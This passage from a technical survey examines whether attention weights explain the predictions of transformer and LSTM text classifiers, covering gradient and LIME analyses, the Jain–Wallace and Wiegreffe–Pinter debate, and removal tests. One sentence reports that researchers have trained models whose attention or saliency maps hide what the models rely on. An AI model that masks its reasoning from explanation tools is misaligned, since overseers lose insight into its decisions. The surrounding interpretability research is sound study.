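and for several heads it is the average of such expressions.

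The first term of the gradient measures how a change in the embedding affects the score through the value when all the attention weights stay fixed. The change passes through $W_v$ into the value and through $W_\ell$ into the score, scaled by the weight $\alpha_t$. Since the vector $W_v^{\top}W_\ell^{\top}$ is the same for every word, the length of the gradient would rank the words exactly as attention does if this were the only term. Lopardo and colleagues think the gradient's dependence on $\alpha_t$ partly explains the correlations that other researchers had found between attention weights and gradient scores.

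The second term is the route through the key. Changing the key changes the word's raw score, which moves attention between words. If $z_t$ rises slightly, the word's own weight grows at the rate $\alpha_t(1-\alpha_t)$ and every other weight $\alpha_s$ shrinks at the rate $\alpha_s\alpha_t$. Multiplying each rate by the corresponding projected value and adding up gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_t} = \alpha_t\,(u_t - f)$$

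Extra attention to a word raises the score only if the word's projected value is above the current average, which is $f$. If the projected value equals $f$, changing the attention on that word does not affect the score.

*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) calls this same difference, between a position's usefulness and the weighted average, the position's "advantage". It finds that training shifts attention towards positions with an above-average advantage. This may be one reason why trained attention maps often look sensible.

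*AlphaToken* (2026) derives the same two terms for a layer of a language model, which it calls "value propagation" and "score propagation". It keeps only the first as an approximation, because the second is divided by $\sqrt{d}$. That argument is weak by itself because, as Lopardo and colleagues note, training can make the query and key matrices any size, so it can cancel the division.

### A worked example

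Suppose that a review consists of the words "the", "dull" and "charming", with attention weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 and projected values of 0, −4 and +2. The class token's own weight is left out for simplicity. The score is

$$f = 0.6\times 0 + 0.1\times(-4) + 0.3\times 2 = 0.2$$

so the verdict is weakly positive. The table compares the attention weights with three ways of measuring what each word does to the score. To calculate the score without a word, one deletes it and rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to 1 again.

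| Word | Attention weight | Projected value | Weight times value | Score without the word | Effect of the word (0.2 minus that score) | Derivative with respect to the raw attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.12 |
| dull | 0.1 | −4 | −0.4 | 0.67 | −0.47 | −0.42 |
| charming | 0.3 | +2 | +0.6 | −0.57 | +0.77 | +0.54 |

Attention ranks "the" first and "dull" last. By size, the other three measures all rank "charming" first, "dull" second and "the" last. "Charming" is also the only word whose removal would make the verdict negative.

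"The" has a value of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum, but removing it raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5. This is because "the" takes 60 percent of the attention weight, which leaves less for the other two words. Without it, "dull" and "charming" have weights of 0.25 and 0.75.

Conversely, if the projected value of "the" were 0.5 instead of 0, the score would be 0.5 with or without the word. Weight times value would attribute 0.3 of that score to "the", although removing it would change nothing. The measures differ because weight times value divides up the score the network produced, while removal compares that score with the score of a shorter text.

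The last two columns of the table are closely related. Goel, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CAOTE*, proved a general formula for removing one token, which for projected values becomes

$$f - f_{\text{without } t} = \frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,(u_t - f)$$

This is the derivative with respect to the raw score, divided by $1-\alpha_t$. For "the", −0.12 divided by 0.4 gives −0.3. The two numbers are nearly equal when a word has little attention, but the derivative understates the effect of removing a word with a lot of attention, because it measures the effect of a small change in attention rather than the loss of the whole word.

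A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and software can save memory by discarding those that matter least. Goel and colleagues wanted the formula to help identify them. Many programs select them using attention alone. Goel and colleagues changed three such methods to use the value vectors as well, which improved the results of all three on long-document tasks, in one case by more than 30 percent.

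Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same formula in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*. When they kept only 128 tokens, taking the queries from a short trial answer instead of from the prompt raised the average score on a set of long-document tasks from 35.9 to 39.8. The removal formula brought only a minor further gain. In their experiments, the choice of queries mattered more than whether they included the values. Both studies measured how well a shortened memory works, which is only indirect evidence about explanations.

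### Gradient times input in the same example

The gradient formula also shows what gradient times input measures in this network. Taking the dot product of the gradient with the word's embedding gives

$$\mathbf{e}_t^{\top}\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_t} f = \alpha_t u_t + \alpha_t\,(u_t - f)\,z_t$$

In gradient times input, the value route contributes the attention weight times the value, and the key route adds a second amount that depends on the raw attention score. Raw scores of 1.79, 0 and 1.10 would produce the weights in the example. With these scores, "the" gets −0.21, "dull" gets −0.40 and "charming" gets +1.19. The total is 0.58, almost three times the output score that these values are supposed to explain.

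The result also depends on the overall level of the raw scores, which has no effect on the prediction. Subtracting 1 from all three scores leaves the weights and the output unchanged, but "dull" would then get +0.02, as if it were weak evidence for a positive verdict.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved in *XAI for Transformers* that gradient times input has the first of these problems in attention heads generally. The scores fail to add up to the output when the raw attention scores and the content of the tokens vary together, which Ali and colleagues consider likely because the raw scores are calculated from that content. They propose treating the attention weights as constants when calculating the explanation, which cuts off the key route. In the example, the scores are then weight times value, or 0, −0.4 and +0.6, and they add up to 0.2.

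They made a similar change to layer normalization, which rescales the hidden states, and tested the combined method on texts, images and molecules. It did better than plain gradient times input, attention maps and attention rollout on most of the tasks. But because it treats the weights as constants, the method cannot show why the network attended to one word rather than another, and it gives "the" a score of zero despite the word's diluting effect.

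### What LIME measures in this network

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how LIME alters a text. LIME picks a random number of words to remove, with every number equally likely, and then picks which ones. It deletes all occurrences of each chosen word and repeats this 5,000 times by default. It then fits a linear model to the altered versions. At the default weighting setting, a version missing half its words counts about half as much as one that is almost intact. This setting can matter a great deal. In one of the paper's examples, changing it turned the coefficient of the word "came" from negative to positive.

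They also proved that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, provided that LIME draws enough samples. Lopardo and colleagues could therefore analyse one head at a time and average the results. In their network, LIME replaces a removed word with a special "unknown" token, which has its own key and value. They concluded that the coefficient for a word at position $t$ is approximately proportional to

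$$\alpha_t u_t - \alpha_{h,t}\,u_{h,t}$$

The first product is the word's weight times its projected value. The second is the same product for the unknown token, where $\alpha_{h,t}$ is the attention the unknown token would receive at position $t$ if it filled every position. The LIME coefficient thus measures how much more the word contributes than the unknown token that replaces it, which serves as the baseline.

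This result applies to long texts in which no word occurs twice. The text must still be short compared with the network's 256-position window, whose unused positions are filled with the unknown token. No word may have a dominant share of the attention, so the three-word example is far from meeting these conditions.

The formula also omits the dilution effect, which is about $-(\alpha_t - \alpha_{h,t})f$. If every word and the unknown token had the same projected value, the weighted average would be the same whichever words LIME removed, so all of LIME's coefficients would be zero. The formula would still give a nonzero coefficient to any word whose weight differs from that of the unknown token. The omitted term is small if the review's score is close to zero compared with the projected values of its important words.

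Lopardo and colleagues compared the formula with the output of the standard LIME program, without requiring the words to be distinct. They found a very good match on a 99-token review. Over the whole test set, the average distance between the vector of predicted coefficients and LIME's vector was 0.81.

The omission affects one of their conclusions, that a word's attention has no influence if its projected value is zero, whatever the weight. Such a word adds nothing to the sum itself, but in the worked example "the" has a projected value of zero and its attention still lowers the score by 0.3.

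### Why an attention weight has no sign

If the attention weights stay fixed, the output is a plain weighted sum, and

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_t} = \alpha_t$$

An attention weight is therefore a kind of sensitivity, but only to the projected value at that position. In the example, raising the projected value of "the" by 0.1 would raise the score by 0.06, more than the same change to either of the other words. The word "the" still contributes nothing to the score, because its projected value is zero.

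Multiplying this sensitivity by the projected value gives the contribution, and the projected value determines its sign. An attention map leaves out the projected value, so "dull" and "charming" can differ in it only in brightness, and the map doesn't show that they push the score in opposite directions. Researchers have tested how often such sign errors occur in larger document classifiers.

The second factor also depends on the chosen output. A classifier with several classes has a separate row of $W_\ell$ for each class, and so a separate projected value for each word and class. To explain why the review is not negative, one would explain the negative class's score of −0.2. The contributions become 0, +0.4 and −0.6, while the weights are still 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3.

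Lopardo and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". Their network's attention map ranks "popular" as the most important word, whether the weights are averaged over the heads or the largest weight in any head is used. No other method they tried ranks it first. All the methods give "questionable" a large score, but only LIME and gradient times input mark its contribution as negative. Attention weights cannot do this because they are never negative. The length of the gradient is never negative either, but other saliency methods can keep the sign.

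Averaging attention weights over heads loses further information, because each head has its own values. Suppose two heads both give a word a weight of 0.5, but its projected value is +2 in one head and −2 in the other. The averaged attention map shows a weight of 0.5, but the word's total contribution is zero.

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, argue that a single score per word is not enough to describe a transformer. In their proof, they compare "perfect" with "perfect perfect perfect". If the output were a sum of fixed scores, one for each word, the repeated version would have a higher output. But attention takes an average, and the average of three identical values is that same value. The proof leaves out position vectors, which real transformers have, so Leemann and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on artificial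 texts whose labels followed such a sum. When they repeated "perfect", the outputs hardly changed.

One proposed method describes each word with two numbers, a value and an importance. It combines these exactly as the one-layer network combines projected values and raw attention scores, and fits them to the outputs of a trained model such as BERT. In tests that removed up to ten random words from a text, the method predicted the model's new output with up to 70 percent less error than the closest competing method.

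On film reviews, the value scores agreed much better than the importance scores with a simple word-counting classifier's scores for how positive or negative each word is (an average rank correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.34). The two were almost equally good at predicting which words people had marked as relevant, but that test ignored the sign because the human markings had none. An unsigned map can therefore match human highlighting well without showing whether a word counted as positive or negative.

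In one review, "the" had a slightly positive value and very low importance, the opposite of the worked example. Whether attention overstates the importance of such words depends on the network and the text.

### Limits of the one-layer analysis

Lopardo and colleagues note that their network differs from practical transformers in having only one layer, no skip (residual) connections and no further nonlinear step, such as a ReLU. The missing skip connection matters least, because the network classifies from the class token alone. That token's embedding is the same for every review, so a skip connection would only add a constant to the score. When they tried adding one, performance did not improve.

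The other two differences change what the weights mean. With a nonlinear step after the attention, $\alpha_t$ is still the derivative of the weighted sum with respect to a value, but no longer the derivative of the final score. With more layers, the positions that receive attention no longer represent single words.

They ran one experiment with a deeper network, a classifier with six layers and six heads per layer, which labelled 82 percent of the film reviews correctly. For one negative review, they compared LIME's coefficients with the first layer's attention weights, averaged over its heads. The correlation was −0.42. They attributed the negative sign to the review being negative, since the words that get the most attention in such a review tend to lower the score. When they ignored the signs of the LIME coefficients, the correlation rose to 0.67.

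We would expect this pattern if attention is one factor of a contribution and the sign comes from elsewhere. But the experiment covers a single review and only the first of the six layers, where each position still stands for one word. Lopardo and colleagues have no formula for the deeper network. They nevertheless conclude that gradient-based and perturbation-based methods give more useful insight than attention weights alone. In the slides for a later talk, however, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2025) write that the explanations from those methods differ widely and that they see no clear choice to recommend.

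## Recurrent text classifiers and the dispute of 2019

The text classifiers in this section pass the text through a recurrent network before applying attention. Each attention weight therefore applies to a hidden state that can hold information from anywhere in the text, rather than to a single word as in the one-layer transformer. Researchers still highlighted the words according to these weights and treated the brightest words as the reasons for the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice and rejected it in *Attention is not Explanation*, although Wallace had presented attention as a source of interpretability a few years earlier. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) published a rebuttal later that year, *Attention is not not Explanation*.

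### The classifier

An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and carries a memory forward, with learned gates controlling how much of the memory it keeps at each step. A bidirectional LSTM reads the text in both directions, as Bahdanau and colleagues' network did, and joins the two states at each word into a hidden state $\mathbf{h}_t$. A single layer of additive attention gives each state a weight $\alpha_t$, and a linear output layer with learned parameters $\boldsymbol\theta$ turns the weighted sum into a prediction:

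$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t u_t\Big), \qquad u_t = \boldsymbol\theta^{\top}\mathbf{h}_t$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into a probability. As in the one-layer transformer, $u_t$ is the projected value at position $t$, and the prediction depends on the weighted average of these values. But $u_t$ can now depend on the whole text.

Jain and Wallace trained this classifier on seven two-way classification datasets, including film reviews, newsgroup posts and hospital discharge summaries, and adapted it for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. For comparison, they trained a second classifier with an "averaging" encoder, which passes each word's embedding separately through one small layer, so each attention weight corresponds to one word alone.

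### The correlation experiment

According to Jain and Wallace, if attention weights explain a prediction, they should rank the words roughly as other measures of importance do, and replacing them with very different weights should change the prediction.

For the first test, they compared attention with two saliency methods. One was the absolute value of gradient times input. They held the attention weights constant, as Ali and colleagues' method later did, to measure how the output responds to a small change in a word when its attention weight stays as shown on the map. The other was leave-one-out, a form of occlusion that deletes the word instead of blanking it.

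They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that appear in the same order in two rankings, minus the share that appear in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. The table gives some of the averages.

| Task and class | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM |
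|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb), negative | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups), baseball (class 0) | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups), hockey (class 1) | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Discharge summaries, diabetes | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Questions about news articles (CNN) | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Simple questions needing two facts (bAbI 2) | −0.02 | 0.68 | −0.01 |

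For the baseball posts, a τ of 0.07 means that attention and the gradient ordered about 54 percent of word pairs the same way, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance. With the averaging encoder, they agreed on about 90 percent. In a revised version of the paper, the one Wiegreffe and Pinter answered, Jain and Wallace reported τ values of 0.08 and 0.65 for the same comparison.

Some of the high agreement for the averaging encoder follows from the arithmetic. With the attention weights held constant, the gradient score of word $t$ is proportional to

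$$\Big|\sum_s \alpha_s\,\boldsymbol\theta^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_s}{\partial \mathbf{e}_t}\,\mathbf{e}_t\Big|$$

where $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the word's embedding. In the averaging encoder, a word affects only its own hidden state, so only the term with $s = t$ remains. As on the value route in the one-layer transformer, the score is then the attention weight multiplied by another number, so some correlation is to be expected. In the LSTM, a word also gets credit through every other state it influenced, in proportion to the attention those states receive. A word with almost no attention of its own can therefore have a high gradient score because its neighbours receive attention.

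Jain and Wallace similarly suspected that the trouble came from calculating attention over states that may reflect every word, then presenting the weights as if they referred to the original words. Holding the weights constant does not explain the low correlations, since leave-one-out recalculates the attention each time and gave similar results.

### Different weights, same prediction

In the second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept a trained network's hidden states fixed, randomly shuffled its attention weights 100 times for each text, and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small, even when the original weights had been concentrated on one word. Vashishth and colleagues' film-review classifier lost five points of accuracy after shuffling, which is compatible with this result because a minority of predictions can flip while most barely change.

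The classifier's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the projected values in a short review all lie between 1.9 and 2.1. Their weighted average must lie in the same range, whatever the weights, so the predicted probability must lie between 0.87 and 0.89. Recurrent networks are prone to this because their hidden states share so much information. According to Bastings and Filippova, Mohankumar and colleagues found that the hidden states within a text were very similar to one another.

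The sigmoid can also obscure a change in the score it takes as input. At a predicted probability of 0.01, the score can fall by 1 while the probability falls by only 0.006. Jain and Wallace measured changes in probabilities, so a confident prediction may look more stable than its underlying score.

The third experiment was a deliberate search. For each text, Jain and Wallace looked for attention weights $\tilde\alpha$ as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In simplified form, the problem is

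$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha),\hat y(\alpha)\big)\le 0.01$$

The total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of attention weights are. It ranges from 0, when the sets are identical, to about 0.69, when no position has weight in both. For many texts, the search found weights with a JSD close to that maximum.

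One example is a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", which the network gave a 0.01 probability of being positive. The original attention map highlighted "waste". When the search moved the attention to "was", the probability stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the prediction. The example is weaker than it looks because the hidden state at "was" may contain information about "waste", in which case the new weights would have directed the network to the same evidence at a different position.

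The discharge summaries were an exception. When the network predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search could not move the weights far without changing the prediction. Jain and Wallace attributed this to a few words that reliably indicate diabetes. If one hidden state has a much higher projected value than the rest, taking attention away from it must lower the average. For patients without diabetes, no such word exists, and the search easily found very different weights.

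### Two objections from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter first objected that attention weights depend on the rest of the network, because the component that computes them is trained together with all the other layers. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from that component and chosen new ones separately for each text. They had not shown that any trained network would produce those weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter did not consider the new maps equally good explanations.

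The separate searches also made alternative maps easy to find. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces their 179 weights to one number. The weights must add up to 1 and the output must stay the same, which leaves 177 directions in which the weights can vary, as long as none becomes negative. Question answering has more possible outputs and was harder to manipulate. Wiegreffe and Pinter also noticed that some alternative maps for questions highlighted another copy of the correct word. In one of Jain and Wallace's examples, John and Sandra both travel to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. The search moved the attention from one "garden" to the other.

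The second objection was that a prediction can have more than one explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that people use attention scores as "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". Several sets of attention weights may lead to the same prediction, but the network still calculated one of them, and the alternatives do not make an explanation based on that set false or meaningless.

This second argument depends on what people want from an explanation. If they want a plausible account, several can coexist. But Jain and Wallace were asking which words were responsible for the output, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that requiring a unique explanation is well defined for that purpose. They agreed that if a model can produce the same prediction with very different attention weights, analysing those weights does not reveal how it gets from input to output.

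### Four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using the classification datasets and the same kind of LSTM. They first trained networks with all attention weights fixed at equal values, to see whether the tasks needed attention. On IMDb, the F1 score fell from 0.902 with learned weights to 0.879 with equal ones. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the network finds. The drop was largest for diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706, and smallest for news articles, from 0.964 to 0.960.

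They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and dropped the news articles and newsgroup posts from the remaining tests, including the dataset on which Jain and Wallace had found their most striking contrast, 0.07 against 0.79. The test also has the same weakness as Vashishth and colleagues' experiment, because a network trained with equal weights is a different network from the one being explained.

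Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the LSTM from eight random seeds to see how much attention maps vary without an adversary. On short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the weights stayed surprisingly similar. For patients without diabetes, they differed considerably between runs, which made the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found there less remarkable. This result is also a problem for defenders of attention maps. If retraining on the same task and data changes which words get the most weight, a map from one network is a poor guide to which words matter for the task, even if it correctly describes that network.

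For the third test, they replaced the LSTM with a simpler network that processes each word by itself. They gave it attention weights from outside, in both training and testing, and measured how well it classified the texts. They compared equal weights, weights the simpler network learned itself, weights from the trained LSTM, and weights from an adversarial LSTM described below.

| Network and source of weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
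|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, its own weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, trained LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, adversarial LSTM's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

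On every dataset, the simple network did better with the trained LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, and on IMDb it matched the full LSTM. The adversarial weights did worse than equal weights on SST and IMDb. Anemia, where the task is to tell chronic from acute cases, was the exception. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this partly to a handful of indicative words that an adversary can't easily shift weight away from, and the adversarial weights did stay closer to the originals on that dataset.

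This is good evidence that trained attention weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they explain the LSTM's predictions. The LSTM had read each test review in full before producing the weights, so the weights could carry information about context into a network that otherwise had none, much as the maps in the translation study gave hints to the student. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the weights encode a measure of word importance that does not depend on the model, which is different from being faithful to the LSTM.

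The fourth test answered their own objection about free-standing weights. They trained a complete second network, $a$, to make the same predictions as the original network, $b$, while using different attention weights. For each text, the training loss was

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\boldsymbol\alpha_a\,\|\,\boldsymbol\alpha_b)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pushes the two sets apart. The adversary uses the same parameters for every text, so it has far less freedom than a separate search for each text. The table shows the most accurate adversaries whose attention weights had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of at least 0.4 from the originals.

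| Dataset | F1, original | F1, adversary | Average change in output | Average distance between weights (maximum 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

These adversaries predicted about as well as the originals. On IMDb, the output of an imitator trained with no pressure to change its attention differed from the original's by 0.011, and adding the pressure increased this difference by only 0.003. Under stronger pressure, the distance between the adversary's attention and the original's rose to 0.615 on IMDb, and the F1 score was still 0.905. Attention was again harder to manipulate on Diabetes, where the F1 score fell to 0.690 at a distance of 0.646.

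Wiegreffe and Pinter emphasized that the searches on single texts had made attention seem considerably easier to manipulate than it is. In one IMDb example, "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", such a search put all the attention on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still spread substantial weight over several. But the adversary's success also supports Jain and Wallace, because it shows that complete, accurate networks can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention maps.

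The adversarial weights may still explain the adversary's predictions, even though they failed in the simple network. With the setting that produced those weights, the adversarial LSTM scored 0.905 on IMDb, while the simple network using them scored 0.700. The adversary's recurrent layers had probably moved useful information to the positions that received attention, which the simple network cannot do. If so, the weights could describe where the adversary got its information. Two networks can reach the same answer in different ways, so neither the fourth test nor the searches on single texts settle whether a given map is faithful to the network that produced it.

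Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiment convincing. They confirmed that adversarial weights exist for LSTMs on some classification tasks, and granted that most of their own results on the trade-off between changing the weights and changing the output supported the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. They wrote that this should give pause to anyone who looks to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation" of how a model connects inputs and outputs. But they denied that these findings made attention useless for every kind of explanation.

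### What disagreement between methods can prove

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) challenged the point on which both sides had agreed. In *Order in the Court*, they argued that a low correlation with other methods is weak evidence about the quality of an explanation. Without a known correct ranking, a correlation only measures how similar two rankings are. If they differ, either could be wrong, or both could be faithful summaries of different aspects of the model.

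They compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which passes differences from a baseline backwards through the network) and two related methods on 500 texts from each of five datasets. One model was an LSTM like Jain and Wallace's, and the other was DistilBERT, a small transformer. For DistilBERT, they used attention rollout in place of raw attention weights. These are the average values of Kendall's τ:

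| Comparison | LSTM | DistilBERT | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency methods with one another | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Attention with saliency methods | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Neely and colleagues advise researchers to stop using agreement between methods as a measure of quality. If low agreement disqualified a method, at most one of the saliency methods could explain DistilBERT well, and they reject that conclusion.

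Their principle is sound, but their averages obscure a result that favours Jain and Wallace. With the LSTM, the kind of model in dispute, the saliency methods agreed with one another much better than with attention. On IMDb, the correlations among LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT ranged from 0.59 to 0.73, while their correlations with attention ranged from 0.20 to 0.25. Jain and Wallace had also found that gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either did with attention, except when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. An LSTM's attention map therefore cannot replace a saliency map of the same prediction, though the disagreement does not prove the attention map wrong.

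Kendall's τ is also a poor statistic for this purpose, because it counts the order of unimportant words as much as that of important ones. In the diabetes results, changing the attention weights strongly affected positive predictions, so attention clearly mattered there, yet its correlation with the gradient was only 0.40. A discharge summary has 1,858 tokens on average, most of them presumably irrelevant to the diagnosis, and the order of those irrelevant tokens could account for much of the low correlation.

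Jain and Wallace anticipated this criticism and replied that irrelevant words should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. That reply is incomplete, because gradients and leave-one-out both measure effects on the output and so may rank even tiny effects alike. Jain and Wallace admitted that attention and the saliency methods might still agree about the few most important words. They also admitted that gradients are not a "ground truth" and that how strong a correlation should be is subjective.

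Bastings and Filippova argue that researchers who trust gradients enough to judge attention by them could use the gradients themselves as the explanation.

### The causal objection

In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) reach Jain and Wallace's conclusion by a different argument. They apply a theory of causal explanation associated with the philosopher James Woodward, in which one thing helps to explain another if changing the first would change the second. To establish this, an experimenter needs a "surgical" intervention, which changes the supposed cause while holding the other relevant variables fixed. For example, if A affects C both directly and through B, the experimenter must hold B fixed to find A's direct effect.

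Grimsley and colleagues accept that Jain and Wallace made a causal argument by changing the weights and observing the output, but deny that the intervention was surgical. The attention layer receives the results of a long calculation in earlier layers, which are also part of the relevant system. They see the same point in Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint about detached weights. Since nobody can manipulate attention surgically, they conclude that attention weights alone cannot causally explain what a model does, a conclusion that does not depend on the experimental results.

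Jain and Wallace's experiments changed only the attention weights and kept the hidden states and the output layer fixed. This looks like an intervention on the weights alone, which measures how much the output causally depends on the way the network mixes a given set of hidden states. The network would not have produced the new weights itself, but that is no objection to the method, because interventions normally separate a variable from its usual causes.

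The objection is stronger when it concerns words. An attention map can lead people to conclude that a highlighted word caused the prediction. But the attention weight at that position controls how much of a hidden state enters the sum, and that hidden state mixes information from several words, so changing the weights cannot isolate the effect of one word. To isolate it, an experimenter has to change the word itself and let the network recalculate everything that follows, as leave-one-out does.

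Grimsley and colleagues also argue that an adversarial map that highlights an unexpected word is not wrong merely because it is unintuitive, since the network may have found a real connection that people overlooked. They warn that a satisfying but false causal story can do harm, because someone who wants to change an automated decision may waste effort on factors that do not influence it. They recommend that researchers look instead to non-causal explanations, such as mathematical ones. The standard example is the proof that nobody can cross each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once, which depends on the layout of the bridges rather than a chain of causes.

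### Which claims survived

By 2022 the two papers had prompted a large literature, which Bibal, Cardon and colleagues reviewed in *Is Attention Explanation?* The claim in Jain and Wallace's title did not hold as a general rule. Their own averaging encoder had behaved much better than the LSTM, and Vashishth and colleagues had found that attention matters more in tasks with two texts. Bibal and colleagues also report continued criticism of the detached weights, including Ju and colleagues' argument that a network with manipulated weights no longer counts as a trained model.

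Two narrower claims held up. Attention weights over an LSTM often rank words differently from saliency methods, although people disagree about what this implies. Very different weights can also accompany the same prediction, as Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed by training adversaries. A reader therefore can't infer from an attention map alone that the highlighted words caused the prediction. Bibal and colleagues count Serrano and Smith's experiments removing attention weights as further support for Jain and Wallace.

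Later work also supported Wiegreffe and Pinter's claim that trained attention weights contain real information. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) grouped hidden states by their attention rank, with the most attended state from every text in one group, the second most attended in another, and so on. They then estimated how much information each group contained about the model's outputs. With a bidirectional LSTM and additive attention, the groups with more attention were consistently more informative, though the order was unreliable when weights were nearly equal. This supports using attention to rank hidden states, but not words. The network also did not necessarily use the information a state contained about the output.

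Other researchers tried to strengthen the link between hidden states and words. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, accept the criticism of attention in recurrent classifiers and propose an additional word-level training objective that ties each hidden state more closely to the word at its position. They report that this makes attention more faithful. When Mohankumar and colleagues trained the hidden states to differ more from one another, removing highly attended positions changed the model's decisions more easily. Making the attention weights sparse, so that only a few words receive any weight, was less successful. According to Bibal and colleagues, Meister and colleagues found that it generally reduced the agreement between attention and other explanation methods.

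These repairs do not guarantee that ordinary attention maps explain a model's predictions. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concludes from the conflicting evaluations that nobody can assume attention will explain a model on a new task. Lopardo and colleagues note that neither side of the dispute has definitive theoretical support. Bibal and colleagues say it is still an open question how to measure faithfulness, partly because researchers have often judged attention by comparing it with gradient methods and LIME, which can also mislead.

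Some researchers have instead aimed for plausibility, training attention to match the words that people mark as important. Bibal and colleagues consider this promising because it often improves accuracy as well. But a plausible map can still mislead, and researchers have trained models so that their attention maps or saliency maps hide what the models rely on. Recurrent classifiers have also remained in use as test cases for work on plausibility. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) returned to attention over a bidirectional LSTM after preliminary experiments with models like BERT suggested that people were unlikely to find the attention of any single layer or head plausible.

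## Document classifiers tested by removing inputs

Jain and Wallace tested attention maps mainly by giving a classifier different attention weights. Working independently at about the same time, Serrano and Smith used removal tests in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), with larger datasets and classifiers with up to ten classes.

### Removing positions from the attention layer

Serrano and Smith started with the hierarchical attention network, a document classifier with two layers of attention. The first layer combines the words of each sentence into a sentence vector, and the second combines the sentence vectors into a document vector. A linear layer and a softmax then turn the document vector into class probabilities. They also built a flat version, with one attention layer over all the words in the document.

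They trained both versions with a recurrent encoder, with a convolutional encoder and with no encoder. The encoder is the part of the network that processes the words before attention. The recurrent encoder processed the whole sequence, while the convolutional one used only each word's close neighbours. Each model either sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics or predicted the rating in a review from IMDB (ten ratings), Amazon or Yelp (five each). This made 24 models.

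To remove a set of positions $R$, they set its weights in the final attention layer to zero and rescaled the others so that they added up to 1 again:

$$\tilde\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha_t}{1-\sum_{s\in R}\alpha_s} \quad\text{for every } t \text{ outside } R$$

They then ran only the classification layer again. Without the rescaling, the document vector would shrink towards zero, which never happened in training.

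Unlike leave-one-out, Serrano and Smith's method leaves the hidden states unchanged. It tests only whether the attention weights correctly rank the attention layer's own inputs, which is less demanding than explaining the whole model. Serrano and Smith call this the lowest standard that attention might be expected to meet. A map that meets it could still mislead people about individual words.

They first removed only the position with the highest weight and compared the result with removing another position chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of test documents with each outcome for the hierarchical network with a recurrent encoder, where each position is a sentence.

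| Dataset | Only removing the top sentence changes the decision | Only removing the random sentence does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
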